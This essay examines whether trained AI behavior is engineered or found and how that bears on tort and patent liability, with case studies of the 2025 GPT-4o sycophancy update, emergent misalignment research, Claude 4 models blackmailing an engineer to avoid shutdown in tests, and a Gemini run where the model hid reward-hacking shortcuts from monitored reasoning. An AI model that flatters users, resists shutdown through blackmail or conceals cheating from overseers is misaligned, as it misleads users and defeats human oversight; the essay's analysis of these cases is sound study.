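# Are trained AI models engineered or found? What the answer means for liability

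## How training produces behavior, and what liability law asks about a design

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, by predicting what should follow the text it has received. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these models through training, an automated process that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs score well on data or on a reward. People injured by a model will usually turn to tort law, which lets them sue over harm that others have caused them. The most relevant branches here are products liability, which deals with defective goods, and negligence, which deals with carelessness of any kind.

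Both branches of liability law developed around things people plan and actions people take. A trained model fits them awkwardly because its developer picks the data, goals and tests, but the training process then determines how it behaves. Some writers infer that nobody designed the behavior, so a court would have no design or careless act to find fault with. Whether that follows depends on how training works and what courts look for.

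### From random numbers to a chatbot

Mathematically, a model is a function that turns inputs into outputs. Someone who writes the function y = 3x + 1 chooses the 3 and the 1. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this example to contrast ordinary software with modern AI. Human coders specify an ordinary program by hand, so it reflects many conscious choices, whereas a language model consists mostly of weights that no person picked.

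Training can set a number in a model without anyone typing it. In the function y = wx, for example, w might start at 1, and the only training example might be that y should be 6 when x is 2. The function at first returns 2, so the training algorithm raises w a little and repeats the process. After many rounds, w settles at 3. Nobody entered the 3, but whoever supplied the example made it the only possible result. A large language model has billions of weights and is trained on much of the text on the internet, and at that scale nobody can work out the result by looking at the examples.

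The first stage is pretraining. Engineers gather the text, secure the computing power and choose an architecture, the high-level structure that organizes the weights. (Most leading models use some version of an architecture called the transformer.) They set the weights more or less at random. An algorithm then feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and changes the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. Given "The cat sat on a", the model should come to favor words like "mat". In symbols, each weight w changes by the rule

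w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L measures how badly the model predicted the correct word, ∂L/∂w measures how fast L would rise if w rose, and η is a small step size. The rule contains nothing about medicine, manners or the law. Repeated over an enormous body of text, it yields a model that is good at continuing a passage and not much else.

The next stage is fine-tuning. Annotators write instructions and pair them with good responses, and developers continue training the model on those pairs until it follows instructions in general. Developers also use fine-tuning to give a model a particular skill or to discourage certain answers, such as advice on making weapons.

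Training by reward works differently, because the model learns from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. Models trained that way began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. According to Ramakrishnan, they learned this spontaneously, because it raised their success rate on hard problems.

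Developers do write the system prompt, a set of standing plain-language instructions that accompanies each conversation. But suppose a finished chatbot tells a user to stop taking her heart medicine. An engineer who searches the code will find instructions for loading the weights and multiplying large tables of numbers, which run for every answer, good or bad, but no line that states the advice. The advice came from the combination of the weights, the system prompt and the user's own words.

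### Defects, tests and reasonable care

American courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when a unit departs from its intended design, as when a ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung. The seller is liable for this kind of defect no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares, such as the lack of a switch to cut a space heater's power when it tips over. The third kind is a failure to warn, for example when a drain cleaner's label doesn't say that the product gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach.

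A court can compare the cracked rung with the ladder's blueprint. When the blueprint itself is in dispute, the court needs another standard, and H2O's *Products Liability*, an open legal casebook, describes two. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, like a kettle whose handle comes off when the kettle is full. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer alternative would have cut risk by more than it cost. Suppose that one space heater in 10,000 starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage, and that a $3 tip-over switch would prevent half of those fires. The switch would prevent an average of $10 of damage per heater, which is more than its $3 cost, so leaving it out is a defect. The two tests can give different results. A meat slicer with a bare blade may pass the consumer-expectations test because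 the danger is obvious, but fail the risk-utility test because a guard is cheap.

Most of the argument over AI concerns the risk-utility test. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, reviewed a decade of American decisions and found that in the great majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could feasibly have sold. They had drafted that rule for the 1998 *Restatement*, an influential summary of products liability law, so they are not neutral observers, and a minority of states still prefer a consumer expectations test. Two details of their account bear on trained models. The alternative has to be a safer product of the same type, so a plaintiff hurt by a chatbot would have to point to a safer chatbot and could not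 just argue that the world would be better off without chatbots. Most courts also judge a design by what the maker could have known at the time of sale.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. It has four elements. For example, a shopkeeper mops the floor and puts up no sign, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist.

- **Duty:** the shopkeeper owes customers reasonable care.
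- **Breach:** leaving a wet floor unmarked falls short of that care.
- **Causation:** the customer fell because the floor was wet, and a fall is just the sort of harm that makes wet floors risky.
- **Damage:** she has a broken wrist.

If a pipe had burst a second before she walked in, she would have the same injury but no claim against the shopkeeper, who could not have foreseen the puddle or dealt with it in time.

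The two bodies of law are more alike than their names suggest. Twerski and Henderson meant their design rule to capture a formula for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in the 1940s. Under that formula, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. The heater arithmetic above applies this formula, B < PL.

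Courts have not fully settled which body of law governs language models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward. But Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Ordinary negligence law applies either way, but it imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A customer defrauded by a careless company's AI sales agent might therefore have no negligence claim.

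### The found-behavior argument

The found-behavior argument is the claim that because training finds behavior and nobody specifies it, design-defect and negligence law cannot properly judge it. It draws together points that several writers have made separately. The version aimed at design law runs as follows:

1. To call a design defective, a court compares the plan that the maker chose with a safer plan that the maker could have chosen.
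2. A trained model's behavior comes from its weights, and an automated process set those weights.
3. Nobody at the developer chose the harmful behavior, and nobody could have said which weights to change to remove it.
4. The behavior therefore has no plan behind it, and a court has nothing to compare with an alternative.

The negligence version turns on foresight:

1. A developer is careless only if it fails to guard against harm that a reasonable developer would have foreseen.
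2. Nobody can read a model's future behavior off its weights, and tests cover a tiny share of what users may type.
3. The developer therefore could not have foreseen the behavior that did the harm.
4. Failing to guard against the unforeseeable is not careless, so there was no breach.

Claiming a manufacturing defect does not avoid this problem, because such a defect is a departure from the maker's plan in one unit, and a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy.

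The idea that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody can justly answer is older than chatbots. Its classic statement is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer passes control to the user by supplying an operating manual that sets out what the machine will do. The user is then responsible if a candle used properly burns the house down, while the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argued that this division fails for machines that learn, because no manual can list what they will do. His example was an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the elevator had changed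 its own settings. Matthias thought programmers were turning from coders into creators of "software organisms", and that harms of this kind were becoming more common as a result.

He acknowledged in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without proper notice of their dangers, which products liability law would treat as a failure to warn. His hardest cases also involve machines that keep learning after sale, so even a thorough test is soon out of date. A language model's weights, by contrast, usually stay fixed from release until the next update, so the developer has a finished model to examine.

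People who build the models have since supplied evidence for the argument's factual premises. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a remark he attributes to his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the work to raising a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, and a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but neither can predict the exact structure that emerges. He adds that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that they did not intend. These admissions carry more weight because he made them while arguing for research into the inner workings of models, not while defending a lawsuit.

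Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, extend the argument to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controlled the output or the developer could foresee it. Agents weaken both control and foreseeability because they adapt to each user as they work, and a tool sold for drafting contracts may end up making financial forecasts. The cause of an accident may also be impossible to isolate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. The fault might lie in a coding choice, imperfect training data, or several subsystems interacting unexpectedly.

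Accepting that nobody could be at fault would still leave open who pays. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Dickinson, who thinks existing law can cope, counts leaving the loss with the victim and the victim's insurer as one option. Another is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and a third is *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident. Mukherjee and Chang want strict liability or no-fault schemes because they think finding fault has become hopeless. A developer who persuades a court that nobody could be at fault may therefore strengthen the case for a law that does not require fault.

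### Writing, predicting and preventing

To say that training "found" a behavior can mean that nobody wrote it, that nobody could have predicted it, or that nobody could have prevented it. One of these can be true when another is false. A dog's owner did not design the dog's temperament and may have had no idea that it would bite the mail carrier that day, but since the owner was holding the leash, the owner could have prevented the bite.

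The argument that trained models are found rather than engineered is strongest on the question of who wrote the behavior, at least when the developer never asked for that behavior. Critics can answer that the developer chose the data and the reward and decided to release the model, and that a plaintiff may compare those choices with safer ones. Much then depends on whether a court must find that the developer planned the behavior or only that it planned the product.

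Who could have predicted an event depends on how specifically one describes it. No one could predict the exact sentence a chatbot will produce for a given user next March, but it is much easier to foresee that a model trained to please people will sometimes agree with things it should dispute. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) also distinguishes users from developers. Ordinary users cannot foresee harmful AI behavior by instinct, because it differs from human behavior in unexpected ways. Developers could foresee more of it if they spent time and money on testing, but they currently have little incentive to do so.

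A developer can sometimes prevent harm without predicting it precisely. If it keeps a model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious use, check users' ages, train the model to refuse certain requests and cut off access. Ramakrishnan describes companies doing all of these. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats such safeguards, along with human oversight and the constraints chosen for training, as concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. Defenders of the found-behavior argument can fairly reply that a safeguard works best against a danger somebody has already identified. Amodei says that the only way to discover a trick that gets past a model's filters is by trial.

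What the developer knew at release therefore matters a good deal, and it divides behavior into three grades. Specified behavior is what the developer set out to produce, such as a companion chatbot's affectionate tone. A known by-product is behavior the developer did not aim for but had found, or been warned of, before release. For example, testers report that the affectionate chatbot also agrees with users' delusions, and the company ships it anyway. Undiscovered behavior is what the developer did not know of at release, as when the same chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning fluids after a rare sequence of messages. Grading real behavior, such as the flattery that followed OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, takes evidence about who knew what and when.

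How well the premises hold depends on the grade of behavior. "Nobody chose it" is false of specified behavior. "Nobody could foresee it" is hard to maintain about a by-product that appears in the developer's own test results, although the developer can still say that it knew of no feasible fix. Both premises are most plausible for undiscovered behavior, but a court would want to know whether reasonable testing would have found it. Developers partly control how much behavior goes undiscovered. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and a rule that excused whatever they had not found would further discourage them from looking.

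## The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update: what the developer chose and what it discovered

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode is unusually good evidence on whether training finds behavior that nobody specified, because OpenAI explained it in public twice. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* within the week, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". On May 2, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded Willison of a good postmortem after a server outage. The second post contains several admissions that a cautious lawyer would have removed, but both posts are a company's account of its own mistake and may leave out the worst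 of it.

OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and its response included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Bloomberg first reported the line, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

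### From user ratings to flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. To build each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. Training ends with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. These signals might measure whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

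The April update combined changes to how OpenAI handled user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

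A small calculation shows how such a change can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal but only 4 on predicted thumbs-ups, because people dislike bad news. A flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

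flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w passes 3/8. If an engineer raises w from 0.3 to 0.4, training will push the model toward flattery, even though the engineer has written no rule favoring it. These numbers are invented, and a real system has more signals and no visible threshold. The mechanism fits the definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their evaluators to make answers look better without being better.

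OpenAI chose the new signal, its weight and the decision to combine several changes at once. The combined effect seems to have surprised OpenAI, since each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI was also unsure of the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It could have investigated further by retraining the model with one change removed at a time, but the post reports no such experiment. In the earlier post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

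### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI put the updated model through its usual checks before release. It generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one, those who got the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass such a test because it flatters. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

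Human testers came closer to finding the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff talk with each new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. Yet the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but none of that work was yet part of its pre-release checks.

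OpenAI could probably have tested for sycophancy directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists it among the failures that public benchmarks already measure, and cites research on it from 2023. But the safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. They largely didn't cover the harm a chatbot can do to well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

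OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few testers felt something was off. It released the update, and afterwards called this "the wrong call". Of everything in the episode, this decision looks least like something found through training, because people made it after being warned. In OpenAI's defense, the warning was vague, and a company that stopped for every hunch about tone would release very little. But spending a few more days on the testers' concerns would have been a small burden. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behavior and personality block a launch even when its scores are good.

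The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff edited the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The repair weakens one premise of the found-behavior argument, that nobody could have said which weights to change. OpenAI did not need to know which weights produced the flattery, because it could replace all of them with an earlier set. The previous version also closely resembles the reasonable alternative design that many American courts ask for, because it was the same type of chatbot, less sycophantic, and already in use the week before. It was still somewhat sycophantic, though. OpenAI described it only as "more balanced", and the company's earlier discussions of sycophancy must have concerned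 versions like it.

### What happens when developers try to steer

One update can't settle how much control developers have in general. Experiments are more informative because researchers can change one part of training and measure the effect.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports the best-known surprise. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as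 a computer security class, the wider misbehavior practically disappeared.

The researchers chose every training example, yet the model's behavior went far beyond what the examples contained. This strongly supports the view that training finds behavior. The comparison with the security class also shows that an experiment could isolate the cause of the effect. Since the paper appeared, a developer who fine-tunes a model on subtly harmful material has had notice that the harm may extend beyond that material.

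Anthropic has studied the problem by trying to remove a bad behavior. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, which probably included science fiction about treacherous machines.

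They first generated thousands of scenarios resembling tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers in which the assistant also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. With more of this data, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), it fell to about 1%.

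A very different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the model never practiced resisting temptation itself. Few people would have guessed that the results depended on having Claude rewrite each answer before training to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

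These results suggest that developers have some control over how their models behave. Anthropic identified a likely cause, changed the training data and cut the behavior by more than 90%. The results also show how little the researchers could work out in advance. They say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in other situations. Training on near-copies of the tests improved scores on those tests but did not improve behavior in a separate audit, so a developer who relied on that method could see better scores from a model that behaves much as it did before.

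Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about steering. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what goes on inside models, and reports that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, since Kutasov and colleagues had to discard several plausible methods before finding one that generalized. Lindsey's team now spends part of its time finding out after the fact why models behaved in unwanted ways, such as trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

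Google has described a case in which steering backfired. Models trained by reward sometimes take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes as an accident. Over the course of training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

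In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Nobody at Google wanted a model that cheated without saying so. But the penalty discouraged mentioning shortcuts, and the model learned to leave them out, much as OpenAI's new signal rewarded pleasing users. The run did not feed into any released model. A developer who watched only the written reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

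### The choices behind a trained model

Legal scholars have compiled longer lists of the decisions developers make. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) argues that judges tend not to look inside a technology and should ask how its makers decided what to put there. Its first example is a coffee machine. The manufacturer is responsible for a bad grind if the machine has a built-in grinder, but the customer is responsible if it takes only ground coffee. The designer may have considered only cost, but the choice also affects who is blamed for bad coffee.

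The developer of a machine learning system makes similar choices. Before an algorithm can learn to recognize spam, someone has to choose the sample emails, decide which to label as spam, choose the kind of mathematical function that training will search for, and decide how to measure the quality of the result. The programmer remains responsible for checking the data and picking a suitable method, even though standard software packages make the process look automatic. The packages treat the data as correct, and a programmer can use them to train two quite different kinds of model with nearly identical code.

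The purpose of a system is also a choice. Selbst and colleagues compare face-matching software at an amusement park, a bank and an airport. A designer for the park would test the software on visitors with painted faces and silly hats, while a bank could demand a stricter match because customers can type a PIN instead. A company that sells "facial recognition" for every purpose leaves others to deal with these differences. OpenAI made a comparable choice with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which measures whether a user liked one answer but not whether the user is better off a month later. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that the update did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

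Choices like these are easy to forget once a product works. Selbst and colleagues give the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed sentencing judges to consult a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. The court acknowledged that the tool might be wrong but showed little interest in how it had been built. Yet courts routinely examine designs in products liability cases, where litigants can question the engineers and obtain their documents. OpenAI's second post contains much of what a litigant would ask for: the signals that changed, the tests OpenAI ran, the testers' doubts and the reason for going ahead.

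Charlotte Tschider makes a similar point about the whole life of an AI product in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024). People select the data, design, train, test and tune the system, and manage it once it is in use. Tschider is less confident that existing law can make use of this human involvement. Several companies may share those decisions, and contracts between them can limit liability, so an injured person may struggle to show where the harm began.

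These lists are good evidence against the claim that a trained model has no plan behind it. A court could compare OpenAI's training with the same training without the thumbs signal, or its release process with one that included a test for sycophancy. The lists are weaker evidence against the claim that the developer could not have foreseen the harm. Betley and colleagues controlled every example in their training set and still got a result that the examples gave little reason to expect. Selbst and colleagues accept this limit, since they do not think a designer should be held responsible for injuries from uses that nobody could foresee. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a choice that was unreasonable given what the developer knew at the time, and connect it to the injury.

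### Which behavior OpenAI knew about

OpenAI specified ChatGPT's supportive manner. It says it designed the default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and it rewarded answers that users liked. If the supportive manner itself hurt someone, OpenAI could hardly say it was an unplanned result of training.

Flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI did not specify it, since the company did not aim for it and had published a document discouraging it. OpenAI's position is that it was undiscovered: "We didn't catch this before launch". That is fair for this particular version, since nobody at OpenAI had measured how far the update would shift the model. But sycophancy as a general tendency is better described as a known by-product, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk in this model and its testers had sensed that something was wrong. Whether a court would call that knowledge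 may depend on documents OpenAI has not published, such as what the testers wrote.

No tester had seen the reply about hunger, so in that narrow sense it was undiscovered. But it was also a case of a chatbot agreeing with a user when it should not have, and before release OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about health and suicide. In court, OpenAI would prefer to describe the reply narrowly, while a plaintiff would prefer the broader description.

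Blackmail by Claude 4 was a known by-product, because Anthropic found it in an assessment it ran while training the models. The advice data that remedied it came later. Most American courts judge a design by what its maker could have known at the time of sale, so the success of that data is more relevant to what to expect of later models than to any fault in Claude 4. The spread of misbehavior from insecure code was undiscovered when Betley and colleagues began their experiment, and the silent cheating was apparently undiscovered when Google's run began. Both would be known by-products for a developer who repeated the same training today.

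A behavior can also change grade while a product is in use. Whatever OpenAI knew on Thursday, by its own account it knew by Sunday that the model was too agreeable, so its flattering answers after that were a known by-product. A carmaker that learns of a bad brake has already sold the cars, but OpenAI was still generating every answer on its own computers. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and finished restoring the old model about two days later.

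## Bacteria and genes: when patent law treats a found thing as made

American patent law has had to separate finding from making for well over a century. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The statute offers one to anybody who "invents or discovers" something new and useful, which seems to include finders, but courts have read in an exception for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Under the product-of-nature doctrine, which applies this exception to things, nobody can patent a naturally occurring thing merely because they found it. In 1889, the Patent Office rejected a claim to a fiber from pine needles because the Commissioner thought allowing it would lead to patents on the trees of the forest.

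The found-behavior argument relies on a similar distinction, so the patent cases might supply a test for trained models. The four cases that matter most all depended on the applicant's claims, the numbered sentences in a patent that define what its owner controls. A claim can cover a thing or a method of making it, and all four disputes were about claims to things.

### Two kinds of bacteria

Peas, clover and soybeans take nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria that live on their roots. Farmers had long bought these bacteria to treat their seeds, but each species suits only certain plants, so a farmer with clover, alfalfa and soybeans needed three packages. Mixtures had mostly failed because the species hindered one another. An inventor named Bond discovered that some strains don't hinder one another, worked out how to select them, and put them together in one package. In his patent,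 he claimed any such mixture of compatible strains.

The U.S. Supreme Court held the claim invalid in *Funk Brothers Seed Co. v. Kalo Inoculant Co.* (1948). Bond had not altered the bacteria, and each species had "the same effect it always had". The Court accepted that the package was convenient and may have taken skill to produce. But the strains were naturally compatible, and once Bond knew which ones to combine, mixing them was a simple step.

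Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He pointed out that everything that happens may be called the work of nature, so that argument could defeat almost any patent. His own objection was that Bond had identified his strains only by their compatibility, and so was claiming every compatible mixture, including ones he had never made. Someone who invents a useful alloy can patent that alloy, but not the idea of mixing metals to get the same result. Two dissenting justices saw nothing wrong with describing bacteria by their effects if no better description was possible. The same dispute could arise over a trained model, since a developer can describe how it behaves much more easily than what its billions of numbers do.

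The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). Some bacteria carry plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome, that let them digest one component of crude oil. To clean up oil spills, the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty put four different plasmids into a single bacterium that could not digest oil by itself. The patent examiner allowed his claims to the method, and to the bacteria combined with a floating carrier such as straw, but rejected his claim to the bacteria alone. The Court allowed that claim too, by five votes to four, because the bacterium had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature". The dissenters thought Congress had shown, by passing special laws for plants, that the general patent statute did not cover living things, but they did not argue that Chakrabarty had merely found the bacterium.

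Chakrabarty and Bond both combined natural parts they had not designed, plasmid genes in Chakrabarty's case and bacteria in Bond's. The Court distinguished them by what the combination did. Bond's strains went on working as before, while Chakrabarty had produced a new organism with a new ability. The line is less sharp than the Court made it sound because, as Frankfurter had already noted, Bond's mixture could serve several crops, which was a new property of a sort.

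### A gene and a sheep

Myriad Genetics located two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in them raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12 or 13% to between 50 and 80%. Myriad found the genes by comparing the chromosomes of relatives in families with a history of the disease and narrowing down where each gene could be. It then claimed patents on the genes in isolated form, meaning cut out of the chromosome.

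Myriad also claimed complementary DNA, or cDNA. Only some stretches of a natural gene code for a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA and cuts out the non-coding stretches, and a laboratory can then make cDNA from the edited RNA. The BRCA1 gene is about 80,000 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) long, but its coding parts total only about 5,500.

In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected Myriad's claims to isolated genes but allowed its claims to cDNA. Cutting a gene out of a chromosome breaks chemical bonds, so an isolated gene is, strictly speaking, a molecule that does not occur in nature. The Court was not persuaded that this made the gene patentable, because Myriad's claims concerned the information in the gene and not its chemistry. A rival could have isolated the gene with one extra pair of nucleotides attached, which would be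 a chemically different molecule, and Myriad would have wanted to stop that too.

Myriad's opponents argued that cDNA could not be patented either, because nature, not the technician, dictates its sequence. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that this "may be so", but that the technician "unquestionably creates something new". The Court made an exception for very short pieces of cDNA, which might be identical to natural DNA because there was nothing to remove.

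A year later the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided *In re Roslin Institute (Edinburgh)* (2014), which concerned Dolly the sheep. Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut had made Dolly by fusing the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep's mammary gland with an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The Roslin Institute in Scotland held a patent on this method and also sought to patent the resulting cloned cattle, sheep, pigs and goats. The court called the method a breakthrough but refused to let the institute patent the animals, because Dolly was an exact genetic copy of another sheep.

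The institute replied that a clone and its donor grow up in different surroundings and so differ in ways such as size, color and behavior. The court noted that the claims did not mention these differences and that the institute, by its own account, had done nothing to produce them. The institute also pointed to a small amount of DNA that the clone gets from the egg, but its application didn't explain how that DNA would affect the animal. The court left open whether a clone with markedly different characteristics from its donor could be patented.

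Cole (2020), writing on the blog *Patent Docs*, objects to the opinion's broader remark that no existing organism found in the wild can be patented. Cole argues that neither *Funk Brothers* nor *Chakrabarty* established so broad a rule, and that the remark conflicts with TRIPS, an international agreement on intellectual property. If Cole is right, the doctrine bars fewer patents than American courts now assume.

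### Effort, planning and surprise

In all four cases the court compared the claimed thing with its closest natural counterpart. The thing could be patented if it had markedly different characteristics and the applicant was responsible for the difference. The Court in *Myriad* said that even a brilliant discovery is not enough by itself, and that "extensive effort alone is insufficient". Similarly, Bond's skill and Roslin's breakthrough did not make what they claimed patentable.

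Patent law does not require an inventor to plan the result, which matters more for trained models. *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine* (Burk, 2021) compares machine learning with hybridomas, cells that researchers create by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. A hybridoma keeps growing in the laboratory and produces a single antibody, but researchers largely cannot predict which one. They may make hundreds of fusions before they get an antibody they want. Patent law has never treated this unpredictability as an obstacle. An inventor who expected a different result, or no result, has the same rights as one who planned everything.

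Congress took a similar view of plants. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 covers new varieties, including cultivated mutants, which no breeder designs. According to *Chakrabarty*, the committees behind the act contrasted a mineral, which nature makes unaided, with a cultivated plant, which nature cannot reproduce without human help. Amodei's comparison of training a model to raising a plant supports the found-behavior argument less than it seems to, because American patent law has treated cultivated plants as human inventions for almost a century.

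Training a model is unlike the cloning in *Roslin*, where the court disregarded differences that arose without the institute's effort. The institute had done nothing to shape the surroundings that caused them. Training is more like making a hybridoma, where researchers do not choose the antibody but carry out the fusion that produces it. OpenAI likewise added the reward signal that probably encouraged the flattery in its April 2025 update, though it did not plan the flattery.

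But Burk goes too far in saying that machine learning systems "find only what humans design them to find". Betley and colleagues chose every example of insecure code, but it would be odd to say that they designed their model to call for enslaving humans. Burk's evidence from hybridomas supports the more modest conclusion that a person can count as the maker of something without having foreseen it.

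### Are weights more like a gene or like cDNA?

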